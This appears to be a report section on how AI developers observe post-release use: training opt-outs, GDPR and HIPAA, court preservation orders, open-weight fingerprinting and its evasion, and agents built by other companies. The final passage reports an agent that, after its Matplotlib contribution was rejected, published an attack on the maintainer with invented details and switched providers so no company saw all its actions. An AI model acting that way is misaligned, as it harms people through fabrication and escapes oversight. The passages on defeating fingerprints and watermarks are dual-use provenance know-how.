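A low opt-out rate can still distort the training data if the people who opt out use the chatbot for different things. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot handles 10,000 conversations, 8,500 from people with training on and 1,500 from people with training off. Confidential matters, such as a lawsuit or a diagnosis, are the subject of 4% of conversations in the first group and 40% in the second.

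There are then 340 confidential conversations in the first group and 600 in the second, or 940 in all. Their true share is 9.4%, but in the data available for training it is 4%. The opt-outs have removed 15% of all conversations and 64% of the confidential ones. In general, the gap between the true share and the visible one is

opt-out share × (share among opt-outs − share among the rest) = 0.15 × (0.40 − 0.04) = 0.054.

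If both groups used the chatbot for the same things, the gap would be zero and the developer would only have 15% less data, which would hardly matter with hundreds of millions of users.

A developer that knows the true share of confidential conversations can correct for their underrepresentation by giving each visible one about two and a half times the weight of other conversations. This works only if the visible confidential conversations resemble the hidden ones. Someone who leaves training on while discussing a lawsuit may have a simpler case, or may leave out the facts that make it hard. Feedback from people who have opted out does not solve this problem, because it covers only the conversations they felt strongly enough to rate.

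Researchers have the same difficulty when they study volunteers. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were paid to export their full chat histories. Men made up 65.9% of the sample, and the researchers warn that it represents only people on one crowdwork platform who were willing to share. Nobody has published a comparable description of the people who switch training off, so the 40% in the example could be far too high or too low.

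For the argument about capability growth, consumer opt-outs are a fairly weak barrier. Even in the example, the developer can still learn from 340 confidential conversations. If a new ability appeared across ordinary consumer use, it would almost certainly show up among people who had left training on. It could stay out of the training data only if it appeared mainly among those who opted out.

### How the GDPR limits training

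European law gives people some of these choices, and has sometimes forced companies to offer them. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT. The service returned in late April after OpenAI made several changes, including adding a way for Europeans to object to training. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies changed their privacy policies mainly because of new products and regulatory action.

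The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses the data for. According to its notice, Google relies on different bases for different uses of a chat in the EU or UK. It relies on its contract with the user to answer questions, and on the user's consent to improve its services with audio and live recordings. To train on the text of ordinary chats, it relies on "legitimate interests", which allow a company to use data without asking first if its interest is real, the use is necessary, and the person's interests or rights do not outweigh the company's.

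If a company relies on legitimate interests to process a person's data, the person can object under Article 21 of the GDPR. The company must then stop processing the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Consent is simpler because the person can withdraw it at any time. After a successful objection or a withdrawal of consent, the company leaves the transcript out of later training.

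Under a separate rule, purpose limitation, a company must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use it for an incompatible one. Someone who describes a café plan to a chatbot does so to get advice. If the company decides a year later to train on that text, it needs consent or must show that training is compatible with the original purpose, given the context, the sensitivity of the data, the likely consequences and any safeguards. Anthropic avoided much of this problem in 2025 by applying its new terms only to new and resumed chats. King and colleagues consider the principle underdeveloped for language models, and it offers little protection when a company lists training among its purposes from the start.

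The GDPR also helps explain why developers usually don't train on business data. When a bank buys access to a model, the developer normally acts as the bank's "processor" and may handle personal data only on the bank's instructions. If the developer used the data to train its own models, it would become responsible for that use and would need its own legal basis.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on how these rules apply to AI. The Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, but only after a case-by-case assessment. It said regulators should ask what users could reasonably expect and whether the company could reach its goal with less personal data. Safeguards can change the outcome of the assessment, and the Board's examples include an unconditional opt-out and a delay between collecting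 data and using it, which gives people time to object.

Under the opinion, a finished model counts as anonymous only if the chance of identifying people from it, or of extracting their data by querying it, is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully and it still contains personal data, a regulator may be able to order the company to delete the training data or even the model. Opting out after training has much less effect, because the weights have already changed and regulators don't routinely ask for a new model when one person objects.

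In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied similar reasoning when it refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. The court accepted Meta's legitimate interests, partly because users could object or make their posts private. The decision was a fast-track ruling on an injunction and did not settle the matter for good. It also concerned posts that people had chosen to make public. People have different expectations of private conversations with a chatbot, so the ruling gives only limited support for training on chats.

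In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing the legitimate-interests basis for AI into the GDPR. The proposal would also tolerate some leftover sensitive data in training sets if the company had tried to avoid and remove it. In return, people would get an unconditional right to object. The proposal cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, which they had not done as of early 2026. Because Opinion 28/2024 already accepts legitimate interests in principle, the change would mainly give developers more certainty. They still could not train on transcripts from people who object, and objecting might become easier.

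### Health data

The GDPR has stricter rules for health data. A company that relies on legitimate interests to process it also needs a specific exception, such as the person's explicit consent. These rules are hard to apply to chats, where someone may mention an illness halfway through a question about holiday insurance. A developer can filter out such passages only if it can detect them.

In the United States, legal protection for health data depends on who holds it. The health privacy law HIPAA covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. If a hospital doctor enters a patient's symptoms into an AI system under a HIPAA contract, the AI company may use them only as the contract and the law allow. OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT for Healthcare by default. If the patient types the same symptoms into a personal ChatGPT account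 at home, HIPAA normally does not apply, and the data falls under OpenAI's ordinary consumer terms. Kwesi and colleagues point out that many users wrongly believe HIPAA protects them in this case.

HIPAA also stops restricting the use of a hospital record once an organisation has properly de-identified it, for example by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, provided the organisation does not know that the remaining information could identify the patient. Identifying details are harder to remove from chats than from forms. King and colleagues describe how contract workers shared Meta chat data with reporters, who identified at least one person from it.

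### Court orders to preserve chats

Courts can require a company to keep conversations that its users want deleted. In *New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers wanted to check whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and feared that deletion would destroy the evidence.

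The order covered ordinary API traffic and consumer accounts, including chats that users had deleted. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with ZDR. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved under the order. The court later told OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

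The first order required OpenAI to retain data, and the second let outsiders examine some of it. Neither gave OpenAI permission to train on any of it. OpenAI said that it stored the preserved data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it. A deleted chat could therefore remain on OpenAI's servers for months without becoming available for training. Other companies could face similar orders, and Anthropic's terms also allow it to keep chats for as long as the law requires.

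### Duties to monitor systems after release

Some laws require companies to watch what their systems do. Kwesi and colleagues mention a California law that requires suicide-prevention protocols for AI chatbots. To follow such a protocol, the software has to recognise a dangerous conversation while it is happening, but the company does not have to keep the full transcript or train on it.

The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. They would require organisations to observe use and retain records of it, although performance figures may often be enough without the full text.

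The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it, and the provider may not be the company that trained the model. If a recruitment firm builds a screening tool on a developer's model, the firm has to monitor the tool, and the developer may never see the logs. When the provider finds a fault, it must correct the system, withdraw it or switch it off. Retraining the model is one way to correct it, but adding a filter or changing the instructions may be quicker. Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

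Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to track and report serious incidents. An incident report could lead a developer to change its next model, but the law lets the developer choose the remedy.

### China's rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, restrict the use of transcripts in some ways that resemble European law. Providers need consent or another lawful basis to train on personal information, and may not unlawfully keep inputs that reveal who a user is. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued security requirements under which providers that train on user input must also offer a convenient way to turn this off, such as a setting within four clicks of the main screen.

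But Article 14 of the same Measures can also require providers to retain transcripts and act on them in training. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through steps such as further training of the model, and report the matter to the authorities. If a user is using the service to break the law, the provider must keep the relevant records.

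The provider could train on the offending transcript itself, or it could write new prompts on the same subject and train the model to refuse them. Either way, the conversation affects the next version of the weights. This training is meant to stop the model from producing certain content, so it probably adds little to what the model can do.

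## Open-weight models running outside the developer's reach

Business contracts and privacy settings keep transcripts out of training because the developer has agreed not to use them. The text still passes through the developer's or a partner's systems, and the terms can change, as they did under Anthropic's 30-day rule. Releasing a model's weights has a more permanent effect. ChatGPT users have to send their questions to OpenAI because OpenAI keeps the weights, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without sending the developer anything. The developer can't require a connection later, because existing copies work without one.

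*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls this a loss of visibility and lists it among the risks of misuse. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that gave up this visibility itself by releasing its open-weight GLM models.

### From download to laptop

Most people would get Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights, from Hugging Face, a platform that hosted nearly three million model repositories in July 2026. Hugging Face publishes download counts, so the developer can see how often the model is downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. But download counts don't measure use, because one copy may serve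 a whole company while another never runs, and neither has produced a transcript at the time of download.

The next step is often quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model's size in bytes is roughly

number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8,

so 7 billion weights take up about 14 GB at 16 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. (A real 4-bit file of Mistral 7B is 4.4 GB, because the format keeps some weights at higher precision.) Quantisation can also make the model faster, at some cost in quality. As Lee, Li and Widder (2026) explain in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, the computer has to read the weights from memory again for every token, and on ordinary machines this often takes longer than the arithmetic. A laptop that moves 100 GB a second could read a 4.4 GB file about 23 times a second, which limits it to about 23 tokens a second. Whoever does the quantising handles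 only weights, so this step need not involve anyone's transcripts.

A company might then fine-tune the model on its own material, such as past exchanges with customers. It may have many transcripts, and some companies do train open-weight models on their users' activity, but they don't have to share any of this data with the original developer. Someone else might merge the fine-tuned model with another by averaging their weights, which requires no text. After a few such steps, the model people use may derive from several others, whose developers may not know it exists.

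To run the model on a laptop, the user needs a runtime, a program that loads the weights and does the calculations. Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp, a widely used runtime, in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors. Popular apps such as Ollama and LM Studio build on it. The transcript exists in the laptop's memory, and on its disk if the app saves a history. The model can answer without an internet connection, though an app could send usage data to its maker, and if the model searches the web, the search company sees the query.

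In February 2026 llama.cpp's founding team joined Hugging Face, which is now involved in distributing, converting and running models. Lee and colleagues worry about the power this gives one company over which models are easy to run. It does not give Hugging Face access to what people type on their own machines.

### Three places to run the same weights

People can also use an open-weight model over the internet, either from its developer or from another company that hosts the weights. A developer that hosts its own model receives the transcripts and can train on them if its terms allow. The table gives the 2026 terms of two Chinese developers. The DeepSeek rows come from DeepSeek's terms of use (2026) and its *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), which cover its API. The rows for Kimi, Moonshot AI's chatbot, come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026) and two Kimi help pages,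 *Data Usage and Sharing* and *Data processing & security*.

| Service | May the developer train on the text? | How to opt out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek app and website | Yes, once de-identified | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" |
| DeepSeek API | Probably | Unclear |
| Kimi app and website | Yes, once de-identified | Ask customer service |
| Kimi business plan | No | Not needed |
| Kimi API | No | Not needed |

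DeepSeek's general terms of use let it use inputs and outputs to improve its technology, and this permission probably extends to API traffic. The general terms count APIs among the company's services, and the separate API terms override them only where the two conflict. They don't conflict here, because the API terms contain no clause on training. Neither did the version that DeepSeek (2025) published in January 2025. In its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) excludes people who use apps that other companies build on its platform. Someone using a small company's app might therefore have their text sent to DeepSeek under terms they have never seen.

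Moonshot registers an opt-out within 30 days, after checking the user's identity, and then leaves both old and new conversations out of training. This is slower than the in-app setting that China's security requirements give as an example. Moonshot does not train on API requests, even though they all pass through its own servers. A developer can train on the traffic it hosts even if it also releases the model's weights, but it may choose not to.

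When a third party hosts a model, the host receives the text and the developer normally does not. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon's Bedrock service copies each model into accounts that only Amazon staff operate, and the model's provider cannot access the logs, prompts or completions there. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, sorts those hosts into ones that routinely keep nothing, ones that keep text only to prevent abuse, and ones that keep it for a stated period and in some cases may train on it. If a host trains its own model on the text, the transcript enters the host's training loop but not the original developer's.

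Routers can also learn something about how models are used. OpenRouter stores metadata for every request, such as the number of tokens and the response time, and uses a model to categorise a small sample of prompts. Figures like these are among the few public clues to how much people use each open-weight model.

A host can also agree to send transcripts back to the developer. AWS's *Data retention* describes a Bedrock setting that lets Amazon keep customers' data and share it with model providers, and some models are available only with this setting. The developer of an open-weight model would find it harder to insist on such terms, because customers who objected could use the same model through another host or run it privately.

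### Watching without transcripts

Tse and colleagues suggest several indirect ways to learn about use after release. A developer can study abuse on comparable hosted systems, assuming that people try similar things with downloaded copies. It can also examine modified versions that people share publicly, and exchange warnings and incident reports with other companies. They concede that these methods do not fully replace direct observation, though they may reveal types of misuse that the developer had not thought of.

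Hosted traffic is probably a biased guide to private use, for the same reason that users who leave training on are a biased sample of all users. Someone planning a crime, for example, has a reason to choose a private copy that nobody monitors. Private users may also have changed the model. If a firm has fine-tuned its copy and connected it to its own tools, the developer's records of ordinary chats with the original version will not show what the firm's version can do.

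Developers can learn more if they host a model before releasing its weights, because they can see unexpected uses and still change the model. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release for this reason. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered it more widely and through an API, and published the weights last. Developers cannot learn from hosted use what people will do once they can modify the weights, so some simulate this before release. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it could become.

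Public derivatives are more informative than either, because the developer can download and test them. If someone publishes a version that is much better at mathematics, the developer can measure the improvement and study how it came about, even without transcripts. But this works only for versions that people share and that the developer knows come from its model.

### How a fingerprint reveals a model's parent

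Hugging Face has a field where people can state which model theirs descends from, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. Over 60% of the models there have no documented parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that works out a model's parent from its weights.

The method works because fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy still closely matches its parent at each position. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so a weight in one has no relation to the weight at the same position in the other, even if the models have the same shape.

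The tool checks this with a sample. In each large matrix of weights, it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers, about half a million in all. It works out where to read from the matrix's role, layer and size, so in any two models of the same shape it reads the same positions. It then compares the two lists of numbers, a and b, by their cosine similarity,

Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²),

which is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape, so quantisation had hardly disturbed the match.

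The tool combines this comparison with three others, such as how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer, to estimate the probability that one model derives from the other. It names a parent only if the probability is at least 90%, and treats anything between 50% and 90% as inconclusive. In a test on models with well-documented origins, it identified the right parent for all 13 that it scored and wrongly matched none of 107 unrelated pairs. The test was small, and Bin Adil and Aamir conclude only that the tool made no errors at this scale.

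The threshold was set high because a false match could lead to a public accusation. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the layer patterns of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it.

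Fingerprints can also reveal the recipe of a merged model. If someone averages three models, the sampled weights of the result, y, are the same average of the parents' samples:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, with α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1.

The parents usually descend from a common base and look almost identical, so a direct fit would be unreliable. The tool therefore subtracts the base from each and compares only the changes that fine-tuning made. For Monarch-7B, whose author had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and the shares are misleading if the list omits a true parent.

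None of this shows what anyone used the model for. Inference does not change the weights, so a copy that a hospital has run for a year has the same fingerprint as a copy nobody has opened. A fine-tuned model's fingerprint shows that someone changed the weights, and roughly by how much, but it does not contain the training text. The developer would have to test the model to learn what it can now do.

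### Where fingerprints and watermarks fail

The tool scans a 7-billion-weight model in about two minutes. If all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face held models of that size, one computer would need about 11 years to scan them, but a few hundred could do it in weeks. Private copies are a harder problem than scale, because fingerprinting a model's weights requires access to them.

Other methods identify a model by its behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, search for prompts that elicit the same token preferences from a base model and its descendants. They tested about 700 variants of five base models and detected most descendants with almost no false alarms. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses patterns related to how models refuse requests and reports high accuracy on 76 derivatives. Prompt-based tests could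 reveal which model a company is running behind its own API, but they require sending the model prompts, which the developer can't do when the model is on a stranger's laptop.

Weight fingerprints also miss distillation, in which someone trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of another. The student may acquire much of the original model's ability without sharing any of its weights. A developer can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint before release, but can't add one to copies that people have already downloaded. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested one such method on a small Qwen model. The fingerprint carried over to the student even when only 5% of the training examples came from the subject area the fingerprint targeted, while five rival methods failed in every distillation test. In a separate test of modifications and attacks, the method detected all 57 fingerprinted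 versions across three models.

A determined person can hide a model's origin too. Rearranging a network's internal units consistently leaves its answers unchanged but moves its weights to new positions, which defeats a position-by-position comparison. One of modelDNA's four comparisons uses singular values, numbers describing a matrix that don't change under such rearrangements, so the tool may still detect an anomaly. modelDNA does not claim to identify the origin of a model that someone has heavily retrained.

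Watermarks mark either the model or the text it generates. One common kind biases word choice in a pattern that a detector can recognise. The software that runs the model usually adds this pattern, so a user who controls that software can switch it off. Developers can instead build a watermark into the weights, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning made such watermarks undetectable. Even a durable text watermark would identify only outputs that someone published or shared, so developers still would not see the prompts or the outputs that stayed private.

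Developers do not seem to rely much on these tools yet. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten most-downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of provenance methods in any of them. This is only weak evidence, since a developer may use a method without reporting it.

### Privacy, independent study and the lack of a recall

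Users often choose open weights to keep their text away from the developer. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to another company, and a laboratory can work without an internet connection. These users do not have to trust a promise about retention or training, because the developer never receives their text.

Open weights also let outsiders study a model more closely than an API does. Some research on how models work requires access to their internal calculations, and independent researchers can use the weights to check a developer's safety claims. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counts research, transparency and reproducibility among the benefits of open-weight models. Developers can also learn from what outsiders publish, so releasing the weights may bring them some knowledge even though they lose access to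 transcripts.

A developer cannot repair or withdraw copies of a model that it cannot reach. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss. When GPT-4o became too sycophantic, OpenAI restored an earlier version for everyone. If OpenAI had found the same fault in gpt-oss, it could have published a corrected version, but every existing copy would have kept the fault until its owner replaced it. Owners who wanted the fault would have had no reason to replace their copies.

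The developer therefore has to build safeguards into the weights before release, and these are often easy to remove. Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 training examples can undo techniques meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Leaving the dangerous material out of the original training data is harder to undo, because fine-tuning then has to teach the knowledge from scratch. But a model that never learned a subject may still answer questions about it if someone includes a textbook in the prompt.

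How much extra harm this causes is disputed. A model adds little risk if it offers little that people can't already get elsewhere, and Casper and colleagues consider the overall effect uncertain. Tse and colleagues still want stricter release thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer that has misjudged the danger can't correct the mistake. This argument is strongest for the most capable models, because misjudging them would do the most harm.

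Hosts and platforms can do some of the monitoring that the developer can't. Hugging Face can remove a harmful derivative from its site, and a hosting company can check who its customers are and look for abuse. This is easier with the largest models, because a model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 GB even at 4 bits per weight, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Most people who use such a model therefore have to send their text to servers that someone else runs. A 7-billion-weight model needs no host, and deleting the original from a platform doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

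## Agents built by other companies

A developer that keeps its model's weights private processes every request to that model, but it may learn little about the work those requests belong to. An agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and turns single requests into long tasks. When another company builds the scaffold, that company decides what text the model receives and what happens to the model's answers.

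According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the model's developer in this arrangement can see the input and output of each call and the account that made it. The developer cannot see the agent's actions in the outside world, the tools themselves, or anything the scaffold did to the text before the call.

### What a single request contains

The weights don't change between requests, so the scaffold has to supply whatever the model needs for the next step, usually the instructions, a list of tools and the relevant part of the history. The model might reply with a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold carries it out and sends the result in a new request.

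One request can therefore reveal a lot to the developer, including any plan or notes the scaffold pastes into the prompt. The developer doesn't see what the scaffold leaves out, and it may not know which requests belong to the same session, meaning the full sequence of requests and actions in one agent's work on a task.

Requests are easiest to link when each one repeats the last with a few lines added, but long tasks often break this pattern. A scaffold may replace the history with a summary, start helper agents with fresh instructions, or run dozens of tasks under one account. It may also change models halfway through. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), most agents let the user switch with a single setting between a developer's own API, a cloud platform, a reseller and a model on the user's own machine. If an agent switches to a local model, the developer's records stop, as they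 would if the task had finished.

### A week's work split between two developers

Suppose a wholesaler's invoices often don't match its delivery records. On Monday the wholesaler asks an agent to find out why and fix the problem. A software company built the agent, which runs on the wholesaler's server. The agent's scaffold sends planning and programming to developer A's model, and the cheaper work of reading documents to developer B's. By Friday the agent has made 600 requests to A and 1,400 to B.

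On Tuesday, B's model reads delivery notes and reports that one supplier counts in pallets while the invoices use boxes. The scaffold saves this finding on the wholesaler's server, as Anthropic's memory tool allows. On Thursday, the scaffold includes the finding in a request to A, whose model rewrites the conversion from pallets to boxes. A's records contain the finding but not the delivery notes behind it, which are in B's records with little indication of why B's model was asked to read them.

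On Friday the agent reports that the invoices now match. Two weeks later the finance team closes the month's accounts and finds that disagreements have fallen from 4% of invoices to 0.5%, but neither developer hears about it.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 600 requests and replies, for as long as its terms allow | B's requests, most of the notes, the month-end result |
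| Developer B | 1,400 requests and replies, on the same condition | The plan, the new code, the month-end result |
| Software company | The scaffold's code and standard instructions | The wholesaler's logs and results, unless it shares them |
| Wholesaler | The notes, the new code, the month-end result, and all 2,000 requests if the scaffold logs them | The models' internal calculations |

If the wholesaler had sent everything through a reseller such as OpenRouter, the reseller would have handled all 2,000 requests and could have kept a fuller record than either developer, but it still would not have known the month-end result.

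The wholesaler also has incomplete information. It can look up every step its agent took and still not know why A's model chose one conversion rule over another. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a company coordinating several agents cannot make a commercial model reveal its reasoning or how it checked constraints.

A developer can observe much more if it hosts the agent itself. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a memory store on the company's platform, with a log of which agent and session each memory came from. Anthropic still needs the customer's permission to train on the data.

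### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic ran into these limits when it studied how people use Claude in agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sources because neither was enough alone. The public API covers agents built by thousands of customers, but Anthropic says it has "no reliable way" to group their requests into sessions. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because it built the product, but Claude Code is a single product used overwhelmingly for programming.

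For the API, the researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls and studied each one separately. Claude read the instructions and history that came with each call, then scored the call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be acting. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because manual checks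 showed that Claude sometimes found it where there was none.

Anthropic often could not tell what an action had led to. One group of calls was for trading cryptocurrency, but the researchers could not tell whether the trades took place. Another group, with an average risk score of 6.0, involved hiding code that steals API keys. The researchers expect that many of the riskiest calls were security tests. A person might also have reviewed an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic never sees.

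The sampling method gives more weight to agents that make many calls. If ten programming agents make 300 calls each and a hundred booking agents make five each, programming accounts for 86% of the calls but only 9% of the agents. The figure of nearly half is therefore a share of calls, and the share of agents that write software could be much smaller.

Rare uses do not appear in the results because Anthropic's system protects privacy by dropping any group with too few calls or customers. If agents at three companies became unusually good at something new, this study would not have shown it.

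Claude Code provided more detailed data. The researchers measured turns, which start when Claude begins work and end when it finishes, has a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without their approval of each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every action. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

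A later Anthropic study again used data from Claude Code, covering about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It adds to what is known about Anthropic's own product but not about agents that customers build.

### Longer turns and the deployment overhang

The 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The length of more typical turns hardly changed.

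The increase was smooth even as Anthropic released new models. If better models had been the only cause, the curve should have jumped at each release. Anthropic suggests that regular users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product around the model improved. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, possibly because many new users arrived and others returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

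Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang" from this, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This evidence is weaker, since better models could explain much of the improvement.

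The smooth curve is suggestive but has other possible explanations. People may move to a new model gradually, which would spread a jump over several weeks. A better model may also finish the same work faster, which would shorten its turns. Anthropic says it cannot separate these effects.

Comparing turn lengths with outside test results doesn't measure the overhang either. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns lasted about 42 minutes at the time of the comparison. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, and a model might finish the same tasks in far less time.

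If the overhang is real, agents can start doing much more after release when people give them more freedom, without any change to the weights. Training had already produced the ability, though it might look new to an outsider. These gains are therefore poor evidence of a capability that training never shaped. Improvements from better scaffolds or from an agent's own notes are harder to explain this way.

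### Why missing outcomes leave little to reward

Suppose the wholesaler had opted in to training, so that developer A could use its 600 requests. A would still have trouble learning from them. In reinforcement learning, the change to the weights after an attempt at a task is roughly proportional to

(R − b) × the direction that makes the agent's actions more likely,

where R is the reward for this attempt and b is the average reward for similar ones. Without R, the developer does not even know which way to push.

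The transcripts may not settle the question. The note about pallets could be correct and the new code could fix the invoices, or B's model could have misread the delivery notes and the new code could make the invoices worse. A's requests could be identical in both cases, including a final message reporting success. Even if the wholesaler later sent A the month-end figure, A would have to work out how much its own model had contributed to the result, with 1,400 of the 2,000 steps missing.

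Running the task again would help the developer by letting it compare several attempts. But according to Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents, such a test needs the task, the tools, a working environment and a way to grade the result. A's records contain extracts from the wholesaler's systems, not a working copy in which an agent could try the task again.

Some transcripts contain part of the outcome, such as a user's complaint or the test results in a coding session. Few other fields give feedback as quickly as programming. When an agent negotiates with suppliers, it might take months to find out whether the deal was good.

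The customer can often connect sessions with results more easily than the model's developer can. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, Jellyfish Research combined activity records from Claude Code with productivity data from GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code. A company with both kinds of record can use them to improve its own agents without sharing anything with the developer.

### What agent builders disclose

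Developers could make up for some of this if the companies building agents published how they work and how they perform. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents what was public about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. The list includes model developers' own products, such as ChatGPT Agent, and agents from companies such as HubSpot and Salesforce. Nearly all used models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine let customers choose among providers, so even the agent's builder may not know in advance which model a customer will use.

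The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing in 135 of the 240 cases. The share of cases with nothing found was highest for business agents, at 66%, and lowest for chat products, at 44%. For 25 of the agents, the researchers found no results from internal safety tests, one of the eight kinds.

Only four of the 30 agents had a system card, a published report on testing, that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that train their own models. Published test reports are therefore most common where the model's developer already sees the whole session. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 of the 30 agents operated at "frontier levels" of autonomy.

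Breeze, HubSpot's agent product, runs on OpenAI's models. HubSpot supplies the templates, and business customers fill them in and decide what triggers the agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform provider cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use an agent, and that customers cannot inspect the model. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tested the product's security, but did not publish the methods or results.

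The Index covers only public information, so a blank entry does not mean the company did no testing. Builders may also tell their model supplier things they don't publish. Every company had four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies sent substantive comments.

### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent with no known owner published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Willison (2026) recounts that it had proposed a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled as suitable for newcomers. Shambaugh had closed the proposal because Matplotlib requires that a human who understands the change be involved.

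The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent presented invented details as fact. It later apologised and kept proposing changes to other projects.

The agent's operator came forward in an anonymous statement, part of which Shambaugh published. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and said they gave the agent little more than short replies such as "respond how you want". The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers, so that no one company would see everything it did. The operator left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

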